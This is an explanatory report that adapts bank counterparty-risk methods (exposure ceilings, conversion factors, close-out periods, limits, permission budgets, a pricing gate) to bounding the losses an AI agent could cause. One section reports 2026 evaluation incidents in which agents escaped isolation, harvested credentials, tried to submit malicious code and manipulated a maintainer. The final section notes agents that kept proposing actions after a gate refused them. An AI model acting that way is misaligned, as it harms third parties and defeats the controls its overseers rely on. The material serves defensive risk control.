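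A quantile makes sense for accidents if the company can defend its probabilities. The ceiling is the safer figure for attacks, because an attacker who discovers the agent's power over bank details will probably use it.

### Dormant permissions and undrawn credit

The invoice agent rarely changes bank details, yet that power accounts for $450,000 of the three-day ceiling. Lenders face the same problem with the unused part of a credit line. Suppose a business has borrowed $400,000 on a line of $1 million. If the business gets into trouble, it will probably borrow more before it defaults, since other lenders may refuse it. If the bank expects the business to draw half of the remaining $600,000, it uses a conversion factor of 50%, and the bank's exposure at default is $400,000 + 0.5 × $600,000, or $700,000.

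Nagaraj and Lee adapt this idea as a "capability conversion factor", which covers permissions the agent does not normally use, tools it could call but doesn't, and ways it could gain further privileges. They do not estimate the factor's size, but they argue that it is highest under stress because an attacker will look for unused powers.

A simple way to apply the factor, again by analogy, is

exposure = active exposure + conversion factor × dormant exposure.

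Over three days, the invoice agent's exposure is $600,000 plus the factor times $450,000. A factor of 0.1 gives $645,000, and a factor of 1 gives the full $1.05 million.

Banks can estimate their factor from how much past borrowers had drawn when they defaulted. A company could get a rough equivalent by staging attacks on a copy of its agent. If the copy changed bank details in 40 of 50 attacks, the factor would be 0.8 and the exposure $960,000. The estimate would hold only for attacks like the ones staged, and a new model might behave differently.

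The analogy is weaker in two respects. First, a bank with thousands of credit lines can expect the average factor to describe its portfolio fairly well, but a single agent either changes the bank details or does not, so the $645,000 does not match any possible outcome. Second, a credit line has a contractual limit, so the factor should not normally exceed 100%, but an agent that uses one permission to obtain others can exceed anything on the company's original list.

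Dormant permissions appear to be common. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) of 202 technology and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Although 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% restricted agents to the access their tasks required. The rest relied on broad standing permissions that they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. The respondents also said that 31% of their agent pilots had stalled or ended, and many of those agents still had credentials. An abandoned agent takes no actions, so a count of its activity would be zero, but someone who obtained its credentials could still use them.

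Cequence sells protection for AI agents and sponsored the survey, so it has an interest in alarming results. The contrast between the 94% and 33% figures is still informative because both come from the same respondents.

### How long it takes to stop an agent

The same survey provides evidence on close-out periods. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 32.2% of respondents said their automated tools could, within minutes, spot and stop an agent acting outside its role, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* adds that another 8% would find the problem at a scheduled review. Seven of the 202 organisations said they most often learned of such actions from a customer or partner.

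If the invoice agent's owner were typical, it would need hours to stop the agent, which could use its whole daily allowance of $200,000 in that time. If the company relied on a weekly review, the agent could have five working days, which would raise the ceiling to $1 million, or $1.75 million with the changed bank details.

These answers are probably optimistic, because respondents said what they believed they could do and nobody timed them during a real failure. Just over 46% said they could not easily produce a complete record of what one agent had done in the previous 30 days. Without that record, a company might stop the agent quickly and still spend days looking for the bank details it had changed.

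Other surveys found similar results. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or no confidence.

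During the close-out period, someone or something must notice the failure, decide that it is serious, cut off the agent and repair what it changed. A switch that halts the agent in seconds shortens only the cut-off step. Credentials that expire after an hour limit how long an agent can act even if nobody notices the failure, provided that the agent cannot renew them itself.

A company could also copy the Basel rule on disputes. If it twice discovered a failure after its assumed close-out period had passed, it would double the period for the next six months. The doubling is arbitrary, but it would stop the company from assuming a one-day response after repeatedly taking three days.

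### Agents that went beyond their authority

All these figures are based on a list of what the agent's permissions allow, but several incidents during safety evaluations in 2026 show that such a list can be incomplete.

*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total on the live internet. One agent tried to contribute malicious code to a public software project, and there was also a campaign to manipulate a project maintainer into approving a change. The agents used their existing internet access for purposes nobody had intended, and did not break out of their test environment.

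A measure based on the agents' assigned task would have missed these actions. A measure based on enforced settings would have included internet access, but an analyst would still have needed to foresee that an agent might use it to deceive a stranger. Similarly, if the invoice agent can email suppliers about missing invoices, it can also email them a false request, and the $1.05 million does not account for that.

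In the second type of incident, agents gained access that no setting had given them. Bhushan recounts that during evaluations at OpenAI, models defeated the controls meant to isolate them and got into other organisations' systems. At Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they collected credentials and moved between internal computer clusters. Anthropic reported a related failure, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by other companies and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

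A calculation based on granted permissions could not have captured that reach, whatever rates, conversion factor and close-out period the analyst chose. Strictly speaking, the reach was not delegated authority, because nobody had permitted it. It still affected the people whose systems the agents entered, who were not the agents' principals.

The incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary business agent would do such things. Cybersecurity evaluations give capable models tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses, while an invoice agent matches bills to orders. The rate of 10 runs in 122 applies to one challenge, and other companies should not use it as the probability in their formulas. But the incidents do show that an agent can cause the failure of a control meant to contain it, so the scenarios should include that failure.

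Banks have made a similar mistake with collateral. A PFE model usually assumes that the counterparty hands over collateral as agreed and that prices move smoothly while the bank closes out. These assumptions nearly guarantee an exposure close to zero for a counterparty that has provided plenty of collateral. Archegos Capital Management, an investment firm that had made large, concentrated bets with borrowed money, defaulted in 2021 after prices fell suddenly and it could not meet a demand for collateral. According to the Basel Committee, the PFE forecast was less than a tenth of the losses that followed, even though closing out did not take unusually long. One bank was short of more than $1 billion in collateral where its PFE model had projected no shortfall.

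A company that assumes its approvals, limits and monitoring all work will likewise calculate a very small exposure for a closely supervised agent. The Committee advises supplementing PFE with stress tests in which the protections fail, and checking whether the model would have estimated realistic losses for past defaults such as Archegos's. A company could do the same with its agents, using the 2026 incidents as test cases.

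In one such test, the invoice agent obtains the finance director's credentials. The limit of 40 payments and the list of approved suppliers then no longer constrain it. If the company pays its bills from an account that holds $8 million, the exposure is $8 million. The company could reduce that figure by moving the money for bills into a separate account that never holds more than $400,000 and that only the bank can refill, on instructions from someone outside the finance system. It would not need to predict how the agent might get the credentials.

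## Limits and monitoring thresholds

A limit is a ceiling on exposure at any one time. One example is an account that never holds more than $400,000. Most limits are less reliable than this, because people have to notice when exposure passes the ceiling and then act. Banks and brokers have long used limits of this kind, and some of the failures have been expensive.

### How a bank sets its limits

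A bank bases its limits on its risk appetite, the amount and kind of loss its board is willing to accept. Suppose the board decides that the default of any one client in a market crash should cost the bank no more than $250 million. Risk managers translate that into limits staff can check every day, such as $20 million of PFE for a particular hedge fund and a ceiling on the positions of the desk that trades with it. Because desks rarely use their full limits at once, those limits may add up to more than the bank wants to risk, so somebody also has to check the total.

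A hard limit blocks any action that would exceed it unless someone with authority has approved it in advance. A soft limit lets business continue when it is exceeded but requires a review. Hard limits depend on pre-trade checks, which calculate the position that a new order would create.

The Basel Committee's *Guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (2024) respond to failures such as the default of Archegos, which cost financial institutions more than $10 billion. They advise banks to limit several measures at once, including PFE, gross positions and losses in stress tests, because every measure has weaknesses. They also cover what should happen around a limit:

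- People outside the business that profits from the trades set and verify the limits.
- An independent risk team approves exceptions, senior managers approve large ones, and the bank keeps a record of each approval.
- A breach that results from a price change gets the same scrutiny as one that results from a new trade.
- If faulty data caused the breach, the bank still reviews it, and grants only an exception small enough to keep the limit meaningful while staff fix the data.
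- The bank has a plan for reducing its exposure after a breach, and the plan works in turbulent markets.

The advice about price changes also applies to agents. If the staff's own payments grow from $150,000 to $300,000 a day, the invoice agent can do twice as much damage by changing bank details, even though nobody has changed its settings. A company that reviews limits only when it changes a permission would miss this increase.

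### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos defaulted in March 2021. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for a committee of the board, found that the bank's systems had been showing the danger for about a year.

| Date | Measure | Limit | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 95% PFE | $20 million | More than $200 million |
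| 22 July 2020 | Loss in a severe market crash | $250 million | $828 million |
| August 2020 | 95% PFE | $20 million | Just under $530 million |
| 1 September 2020 | Loss in a milder "bad week" | $250 million | Nearly $500 million |

Staff knew about these breaches and found reasons to discount them. The bank had changed how it calculated PFE in January 2020, and risk managers no longer trusted the results. When the severe crash scenario showed a breach, the business side argued for a milder scenario, and the risk team agreed. A committee that included senior managers discussed Archegos in September but set no deadline for fixing the breaches, and did not discuss the client again for nearly six months. In early 2021 the risk team lowered Archegos's credit rating and raised its PFE limit to $50 million, although the bank's guidance for that rating allowed at most $10 million.

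Credit Suisse's business side feared that Archegos would move to a competitor if the bank demanded much more collateral. That fear may well have been justified, but losing a client usually costs a bank less than a default. Another fund, Malachite, had earned Credit Suisse $6.9 million over the whole relationship before its default cost the bank $214 million in March 2020.

The PFE figure of $530 million was far too low as a forecast, but it was still a good warning because it was 26 times the limit. A limit can therefore be worth enforcing even when the measure behind it is too crude to predict losses. Credit Suisse's staff had some grounds for doubting the figure, but they allowed the breach to continue in the meantime.

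Archegos kept trading while nobody at Credit Suisse decided what to do about its limit breaches. After the loss, the bank introduced strict time limits for correcting breaches and capped its clients' gross positions. A company can give each breach by an AI agent a named owner and a deadline, and withdraw the permission if the deadline passes, so that the agent doesn't keep it merely because nobody has made a decision.

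### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

Credit Suisse had months to act, but Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had less than an hour. Its software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, a setting meant for new code activated an old function on one of its eight servers, because a technician had copied the new code to only the other seven. The old function could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more orders to the exchanges.

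According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, sold short another $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The main monitoring screen showed positions but not the limits, produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

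At the average rate that morning, Knight's positions would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Better alerts might have shortened the 45-minute episode, but only an automatic block could have kept the positions near the limit.

The position limits that Knight set for some of its trading groups also left out orders that were still waiting to trade. The same omission could let the invoice agent exceed its daily limit of $200,000. If the agent has paid $190,000 and has another $20,000 in the queue, a check that counts only completed payments will show $10,000 remaining, even though the total is already $10,000 over the limit.

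Knight's failures violated the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first it brought under the rule.

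The rule is a useful precedent for agents because it places the check between the software and the market, where it can stop an order whether it comes from old code, a model's mistake or an attacker.

### Ceilings on one action and on the total

The simplest version for an agent has two ceilings. If c(a) is the largest loss that action a could cause, then

c(a) ≤ L for every action, and Σ c(a) ≤ B for all the actions whose outcome is still open.

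L stops a single disastrous action, while B stops a long series of small ones, such as Knight's flood of orders. Payments found to be sound drop out of the sum that B limits, which makes room for new ones, whereas a cumulative budget stays spent until someone renews it.

Both ceilings depend on an honest estimate of c(a). If staff pay a supplier $20,000 a day and would take ten days to notice that its bank details had changed, c(a) for the change is $200,000. With L at $5,000, the agent could not make the change on its own.

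Trading agents need more than two ceilings. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, an example agent may place orders of up to $10,000. That limit alone would allow 1,000 orders of $9,000 each, or $9 million in total. The failures at Knight and Société Générale suggest a wider set:

| Ceiling | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | A single oversized trade | Thousands of small trades |
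| Number of orders | A runaway loop, as at Knight | A few very large trades |
| Net exposure | A large bet in one direction | A bet hidden behind a false offset |
| Gross exposure | Large offsetting positions, real or fictitious | A small position in a very volatile asset |
| Loss in one day | A position that has already gone wrong | A position that will go wrong tomorrow |

*Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) describes the checks for payments that an AI system proposes and a bank releases. In the basic example, payments share a cap of 100 units, and any payment above 50 units needs a person's approval. Earlier payments have used 20 units when the system proposes one of 60, which would bring the total to 80. If another payment of 30 goes through while the approver is deciding, the total would reach 110, so the bank has to hold the larger payment even though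 its first assessment was correct. The bank therefore repeats the check at release and books the payment in the same step, so that no other payment can use the remaining units in between.

A further check is whether the bank could cover the losses if payments went wrong. In each scenario the bank has defined, every possible loss must be matched by funds that are allowed to cover it. Suppose a company has an insurance policy that pays up to $100,000 for fraud only, and a $50,000 reserve that can cover any loss. It faces possible losses of $60,000 from fraud and $70,000 from errors. The total cover of $150,000 exceeds the total loss of $130,000, but only the reserve can pay for errors, and it is $20,000 short.

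Kurz and colleagues tested both ideas on constructed cases. In 23 of 123 event sequences where the full check held a payment, a system that relied on its earlier assessment released it. In a grid of 576 combinations of losses and cover, adding up the cover led to approval of 69 combinations in which the cover could not pay for the losses. The tests confirm that the shortcuts can fail, but because the researchers chose the cases, the rates do not predict how often real payments would run into these problems.

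### When the evidence behind a limit lapses

A limit that was reasonable last month may be too high today. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, the principal sets a maximum, and the agent's current authority within it depends on evidence such as test results. The evidence must be valid (for example, genuine and unexpired) and must apply to present conditions.

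A trading agent may pass its tests in calm markets and then face higher volatility than the tests covered. The results are still valid for calm markets, but they don't apply to the new conditions, even though the agent hasn't changed. In the paper's example, the agent can then no longer trade on its own and is limited to simulated trades below $1,000 that need a person's approval. It can regain its authority if the market calms down or new tests cover the new conditions.

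Orders approved before a change to the agent's authority are a separate danger, because they may still be waiting in a queue. The system numbers each version of the agent's authority and stamps every approved order with the current number. When version 42 replaces version 41, a checkpoint rejects any order stamped 41, and the agent has to request approval again.

The design has run only in a trading prototype with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as intended and rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. The study did not test the design on payments or examine whether a record of good performance should earn an agent more authority.

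For the invoice agent, the relevant evidence might be the earlier sample of 3,000 payments, which put the hazard below 0.001. That evidence would not apply to a new model. The company could respond by cutting the limit to $1,000 a payment, with a clerk's approval, until staff have checked a new sample. Another 3,000 payments would take 75 days, so if the supplier updates the model every two months, the agent would never regain its full authority. A sample of 300 would take eight days, but with no harmful payments it would show only that the hazard is probably below 0.01, ten times the old bound.

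*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes the same difficulty in systems that retrain while in use, because the system making decisions may no longer be the one the firm validated. Aldridge and Krawciw propose continuous alarms instead of periodic reviews. One alarm for trading systems tracks how strongly decisions vary with costs and compares this with the level at validation. So far they have demonstrated it only on synthetic data.

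A simpler safeguard is an expiry date. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a table for security agents that records, for each workflow, how independently the agent may take each kind of action and who answers for it. The table also lists the point where a person can intervene, the harm that remains possible, the events that reopen the decision and its expiry date. An expiry date helps when nobody notices a relevant change, because the authority lapses unless someone renews it.

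### Levels for the invoice agent

A monitoring threshold is a level of exposure or budget use that triggers a warning, a review or a stop. The levels below and the figures for an ordinary day are invented.

| Daily measure | Ordinary day | Warning to a clerk | Manager's approval to continue | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments made or queued | $90,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
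| Changes of bank details | 0 | None | Every change | After 3 |
| Records read | 1,500 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Invoices deleted | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |

The warning has to come early enough for the clerk to do something. The highest safe level is

warning level = next automatic level − (highest rate × response time).

Kurz and colleagues break the response time into detecting the problem, notifying someone, assessing it and stopping the action. Suppose these steps take 10, 5, 30 and 15 minutes, an hour in total. If the payment system enforces a gap of 12 minutes between payments, the agent can pay out $25,000 in that hour. The manager's approval is needed at $150,000, so the warning must come by $125,000 to give the clerk time to act first. The table sets it at $120,000. Without the enforced gap, the clerk could be too late, and only the automatic levels would matter.

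If the manager is away, the payments should wait. Kurz and colleagues recommend that every held payment have a responsible person, a backup and a deadline. When the deadline passes, the case goes to someone more senior, but the payment stays on hold.

Separate limits and thresholds for each action can miss the dangerous combination of a change of bank details and a payment to the new account. If a supplier's details have changed in the past ten days, the company could hold every payment to that supplier until a clerk has phoned them on a number that was on file before the change.

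An attacker who knows the levels can also stay below them. Payments of $115,000 a day would raise no warning and would total $345,000 in three days. The warning level still reduces the possible loss from $600,000, but it does not reveal such an attack.

### Comparing predictions with losses

Backtesting compares a model's predictions with what later happened. If a bank's 95% PFE is accurate, exposure should exceed it in about 5% of cases. If that happens in 15% of cases, the model underestimates exposure.

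The method works well for the invoice agent's ordinary mistakes. With a hazard of 0.001, about 10 of the 10,000 payments the agent makes in a year of 250 working days should be harmful. If staff find 25, the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the company should raise its estimate of the hazard.

Estimates of large losses are much harder to test. In the earlier example, a harmful payment occurs on 4.8% of days, or about 12 days a year, and the company's 95% quantile of $600,000 means that at most 5% of harmful payments should cause a larger loss. Suppose the true share is 10%. A year with 12 harmful payments would still have a 28% chance of including no loss above $600,000. The company would need 59 harmful payments in a row without such a loss to be 95% confident that the true share is below 5%. That would take about five years, during which the model and its permissions would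 have to stay the same.

The Basel Committee advises banks to backtest PFE on hypothetical portfolios as well as real ones, which produces more cases than a bank's own history. A company can also test the parts of its estimate that it can observe without suffering a large loss. It could plant a forged invoice each month and time how long staff take to stop the agent. If the company assumed one day and staff take three in the drills, its estimate is too low, even if no real attack has ever succeeded. The drills may still understate the response time, because staff who expect them will probably respond faster than usual.

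### False alarms, tired reviewers and old limits

Lower warning levels catch problems earlier but produce more false alarms. Suppose the agent's ordinary daily payments are normally distributed with a mean of $90,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000. A warning level of $120,000 would be exceeded on about 17 ordinary days a year. Lowering it to $100,000 would raise that to about 77 days, and a clerk who has investigated dozens of false alarms may stop looking closely. If the busy days cluster at the end of the month, a higher warning level for those days would avoid many of the false alarms, but it would also let an attacker take more money then without triggering a warning.

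Monitoring each payment has a similar drawback because harmful payments are rare. Over a year of 10,000 payments, a monitor that flags 95% of harmful payments and 1% of harmless ones would flag nine or ten harmful payments and about 100 harmless ones, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be false. One agent would trigger about two alarms a week, which is manageable, but a company with 50 such agents would have about 100 a week.

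Requiring approval for everything is not a reliable safeguard. A clerk who reviews every payment would see about 1,000 good ones for each harmful one, and might well start approving them by reflex. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, a vendor's comments to international regulators, describes this as oversight that formally exists but has turned into routine approval. Certavixx also warns that an AI monitor may fail along with the agent it watches if both rely on the same model or data. The levels in the table above reserve the manager's approval for unusual days and changes of bank details, which are rare enough to justify a phone call.

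Companies can also keep limits out of habit. The invoice agent's $200,000 limit is 40 payments of $5,000, and nobody calculated it from what the company could afford to lose. The Basel Committee warns against limits so high that risk builds up unchecked and limits so low that they do not credibly reflect the bank's tolerance for risk. If the agent hits a low limit every week, staff will get used to granting exceptions and will no longer be able to use the limit to tell an attack from normal activity.

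Based on the figures above, the company could cut the automatic stop from $200,000 to $150,000 and interrupt an ordinary day only about once every three years. The three-day ceiling on the agent's own payments would fall from $600,000 to $450,000. Few changes to the agent would reduce its exposure with so little disruption, but the company has to compare the limit with actual use to see that it can be lowered.

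### What supervisors expect

US banking regulators have not set specific rules for measuring or limiting AI agents. On 17 April 2026, three of them issued new guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will rely on a faulty quantitative model. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

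The OCC withdrew its 2011 guidance at the same time. According to Aldridge and Krawciw, it called for independent validation, continuing monitoring and an analysis of outcomes, which would include backtesting. Banks therefore have no current model-risk guidance on how to do these things for an agent.

The exclusion of AI agents may not cover the tools a bank uses to measure them. The OCC defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates, and it excludes simple arithmetic. A statistical simulation of an agent's losses would probably count as a model. The ceiling, a payment rate multiplied by a close-out period, probably would not, because it is simple arithmetic.

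The exclusion also does not free banks from controlling their agents. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's commentary, points out that under the next sentence of the guidance, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tools the guidance does not cover. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) adds that the regulators plan to ask for public comment on AI models, including agents. Older rules may also apply. The market access rule covers a broker's orders to an exchange, and the SEC's description of it contains no exception for orders generated by an AI agent.

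The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has gone further in a consultation on adopting AI. According to Certavixx Technologies, the draft's controls for agents are: an individual identifier for each agent, prohibited actions, approval checkpoints, two authorisations for financial transactions, audit trails and emergency stops. The draft lets firms choose among its practices. Certavixx objects that some controls should be compulsory, because strong controls elsewhere cannot make up for unrestricted access to customers' money or an untested emergency stop. Certavixx sells into this market, but Knight's experience supports its objection. Knight had several checks earlier in its order system, and none of them made up for the missing block at the end.

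Many financial firms have yet to write rules of their own. Aldridge and Krawciw found that only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings reported a formal policy governing it. In their LinkedIn poll, 88% of finance professionals said their firm had no working framework for agents, though the respondents chose to take part and may not be typical.

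## Permission budgets for one agent and its sub-agents

Because a limit frees up room whenever staff confirm that a payment was sound, an agent can go on taking risks indefinitely, as long as it never takes too many at once. A permission budget caps the running total instead. If c(a) is the charge for an action and B is the budget, the agent may take its next action, aₜ, only if

c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₜ) ≤ B.

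An ordinary permission allows an action no matter how often the agent has taken it. Under a budget, the system may block a permitted action if earlier actions have used up the allowance.

Suppose the company gives the invoice agent a budget of $500,000 for changing suppliers' bank details. Each change uses $200,000 of it, the earlier estimate of ten days' misdirected payments to one supplier. Two changes use $400,000, so the system blocks a third, even though it is no more dangerous than the first. With a $500,000 limit instead of a budget, the agent could continue once a clerk had confirmed one of the earlier changes by phone. The budget stays spent until a manager renews it, which gives the manager a reason to review what the agent has done.

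### Risk tokens for secret documents

Budgets of this kind are older than AI agents. In December 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, criticised how the government protected classified documents. According to The Washington Times (2004), the panel wanted access to depend on the risk of each transaction instead of on a label based on the damage that disclosure could cause. For example, showing a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy.

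Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) describes how the panel would set the total. The government would first decide how many secret documents it could accept losing in a year. That number has to be above zero, because every operation carries some risk. Agencies would then share information more widely until they reached the acceptable level. JASON expected agencies to use the whole budget, because it thought minimising risk was the wrong aim.

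*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) explains that the unit of account, one token, represented the risk of letting an average employee with Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day. Riskier access required more tokens. Employees would receive a new supply each year, and anyone who ran out would ask a manager for more.

Researchers at IBM and the Department of Defense turned the idea into a formal model. Under traditional multi-level security, a system compares a person's clearance with a document's classification and grants or denies access. In *Fuzzy multi-level security*, Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) argued that such decisions always involve uncertainty and that a system should account for it explicitly. In a related patent, *System and method for fuzzy multi-level security*, Cheng, Halevi and colleagues divided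 risk into acceptable, intermediate and unacceptable ranges. In the intermediate range, employees could gain access by drawing on a risk allowance.

*Risk Adaptive Information Flow Based Access Control*, a patent application by Keser, Rohatgi and colleagues from the same group, lists three ways to divide the total among employees: central allocation, allocation on request and a free market. In 2008 Ian Molloy, Pau-Chen Cheng and Pankaj Rohatgi proposed a market in which employees could see the price of access before buying tokens for it.

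These schemes relied partly on self-interest. Under a 2013 design that Parkinson and colleagues consider the most complete, people who used up their budgets quickly were more likely to face an audit. Its designers worried that people would rush to use budgets that were about to expire, and found it hard to decide how much of the budget each task should use. An agent can check how much each action will use without getting tired, but it doesn't fear an audit and has no reason of its own to save. Software outside the agent therefore has to enforce the budget.

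### An irreversibility budget

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an irreversibility budget for military AI agents. (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use the same name for a budget that covers a whole fleet.) Sahoo's concern is that many small actions, each of them authorised, can add up to something that nobody can undo. Every tool call has an irreversibility score ι(a) between 0 and 1, and the system keeps a running total:

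I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ).

When the total reaches the budget set by the commander, the agent pauses until a human reauthorises it. The agent must also submit its planned tool calls with an estimate of how much of the budget they will use. Without this estimate, an agent that had used 4.9 of a budget of 5 could take an action scored 1.0 and pause only at 5.9, because an action counts towards the total only once it is taken.

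The scores can easily be wrong for the job. On the irreversibility scale from Xu and colleagues, a payment scores 0.90 and a change of bank details 0.20. With those scores and a budget of 5, the invoice agent would pause after six payments, even of $50 each, but it could change the bank details of 25 suppliers before pausing.

Adding up scores also affects how people and agents divide their work. Chen found that ten small coupons could avoid the charge that one large refund would incur. Sahoo's budget has the opposite problem, because ten payments of $500 use ten times as much of it as one payment of $5,000. An agent running low on budget has a reason to combine its payments into one, which a reviewer may find harder to check. Basing the charge on the money at risk avoids both problems, since the ten payments use the same amount of budget as the single one.

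In Sahoo's wider framework, the lowest of six measures determines how freely the agents may act. One of the six is the fraction of the irreversibility budget still unspent. If any measure falls below 0.6, the system freezes the budget and allows only reversible actions. An agent would lose its irreversible actions after using 40% of its budget, so a commander who allowed 5 irreversible actions would in practice be allowing about 2.

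In Sahoo's invented mission, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5 and share a collective budget of 25. Under the 0.6 rule, they would stop at about 16 in total and never reach the collective budget. A trial would probably have exposed this conflict between the rules.

### A price before every action

Chen's design, the Actuarial Action Interface, borrows from insurance. The agent has no passwords or other credentials for the company's systems. It can only propose actions to a gate, which handles each proposal in three steps:

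1. **Quote.** The gate works out what the action would do and compares it with a safe default, a harmless substitute that the company has chosen in advance. It estimates how much more the action could cost than the default, and adds a safety margin to get the reserve.
2. **Bind.** If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the gate sets it aside and issues a token for that action alone. Otherwise it uses the safe default or refers the proposal to a person.
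3. **Commit.** The gate checks that the action, the rules and the relevant data are the same as when it gave the quote. If they are, the action goes ahead. If not, the gate has to quote again or use the safe default.

The safe default depends on which of Chen's seven classes the action belongs to. The gate replaces a deletion with a log entry of the proposal, and a large payment with a draft for someone to approve. If the invoice agent did not have enough permission budget to change a supplier's bank details, the gate would produce a preview of the change for a clerk to check.

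An agent could avoid a large reserve by making a vague proposal, so when one is unclear, the gate lists up to five plausible interpretations and records the highest of their reserves.

The budget falls by the amount of the reserve, whatever happens afterwards. If the gate reserves $1,000 for a deletion that turns out to be harmless, the agent does not get the $1,000 back. An agent can therefore use up its budget without causing any loss.

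In return, Chen can offer a guarantee about the whole run. Suppose the company wants to be 95% sure that total losses never exceed total reserves, and expects the agent to take 50 priced actions. Each reserve must then cover its own action's loss with a probability of 99.9%. The chance that at least one of the 50 reserves falls short is at most 50 × 0.1%, or 5%.

The guarantee is reliable only if the 99.9% figure is accurate. Confirming that figure, as with the hazard of a payment, would take about 3,000 comparable actions without a shortfall, and the sample might include no attacks. Chen leaves testing this assumption on new data to later work.

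### The Authority Frontier

A larger reserve budget allows the agent to do more. Chen plots this relationship as a curve called the Authority Frontier, which shows the share of the agent's proposed authority that the gate releases at each budget. More consequential actions count for more. If an agent proposes three equally weighted actions that require reserves of 100, 300 and 600, in that order, the gate releases a third of the proposed authority with a budget of 100, two-thirds with 400 and all of it with 1,000.

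Chen measured the curve in four environments by replaying the same proposals under different budgets.

| Environment | Proposals replayed | Reserve needed to release half the authority | Most authority released in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 5 simulated requests | 289 | 100% |
| Online retail | 30 recorded sessions | 576 | 100% |
| Airline bookings | 30 recorded sessions | 1,014 | 79% |
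| Database maintenance | 360 recorded sessions | 6,457 | 55% |

The database agent needed about 22 times as much reserve as the refund agent. One passage in the paper puts the database agent's reserve above 8,000, the largest budget tested, but that conflicts with the 55% release reported at that budget.

Chen attributes the order of the four environments to how irreversible their most serious actions are. The 22-fold range, however, is partly a result of the prices Chen assumed, such as the gate's price of about 6,400 for deleting a database table. The range still shows that a company should not copy a budget from one kind of work to another.

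The database results also show that a small change in the budget can greatly change the losses. With a budget of 5,250, the gate released no priced actions and nothing was lost. At 6,250, it let some edits through, and the average loss was $227 per session. At 6,500, only 4% more, 53% of the sessions included a destructive action and the average loss rose to $947, close to the $1,075 without a gate. When one action is priced far above the others, a budget works much like an ordinary permission for that action.

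A budget offers more control than a fixed cap on each action when an agent takes many actions of different sizes. In the refund simulation, a fixed cap released 75% of the authority, with an average loss of $287, while a reserve budget of 700 released 77%, with an average loss of $147. This comparison rests on only five simulated requests.

### Three models and a live database

In the replays, the gate's decisions could not affect what the agents proposed next. Chen therefore also connected three models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1) to a live database through the gate. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clean up outdated rows. Chen ran each combination of model, task and settings five times, for 150 runs in total.

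With a budget of 500, none of the 30 runs caused a loss. Without the gate, the same tasks lost $1,350 and $700 per run. The gate was almost certain to prevent these losses, because the harmful actions needed reserves more than ten times the budget.

With a budget of 6,500, both GPT models deleted the table in all five runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two. The gate could check only whether a deletion fit within the agent's budget, not whether it was a mistake, so a budget large enough to allow a necessary deletion also allowed a mistaken one.

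The models also differed in how much they kept trying after a refusal. In the table task, GPT-5.4 mini made an average of two more priced proposals after its first refusal, and GPT-4.1 mini made one. In the other task the order was reversed. Five runs per setting are too few to rank the models, but they show that an agent may keep trying after a refusal. It may eventually find a way to do the same thing that uses less of the budget.

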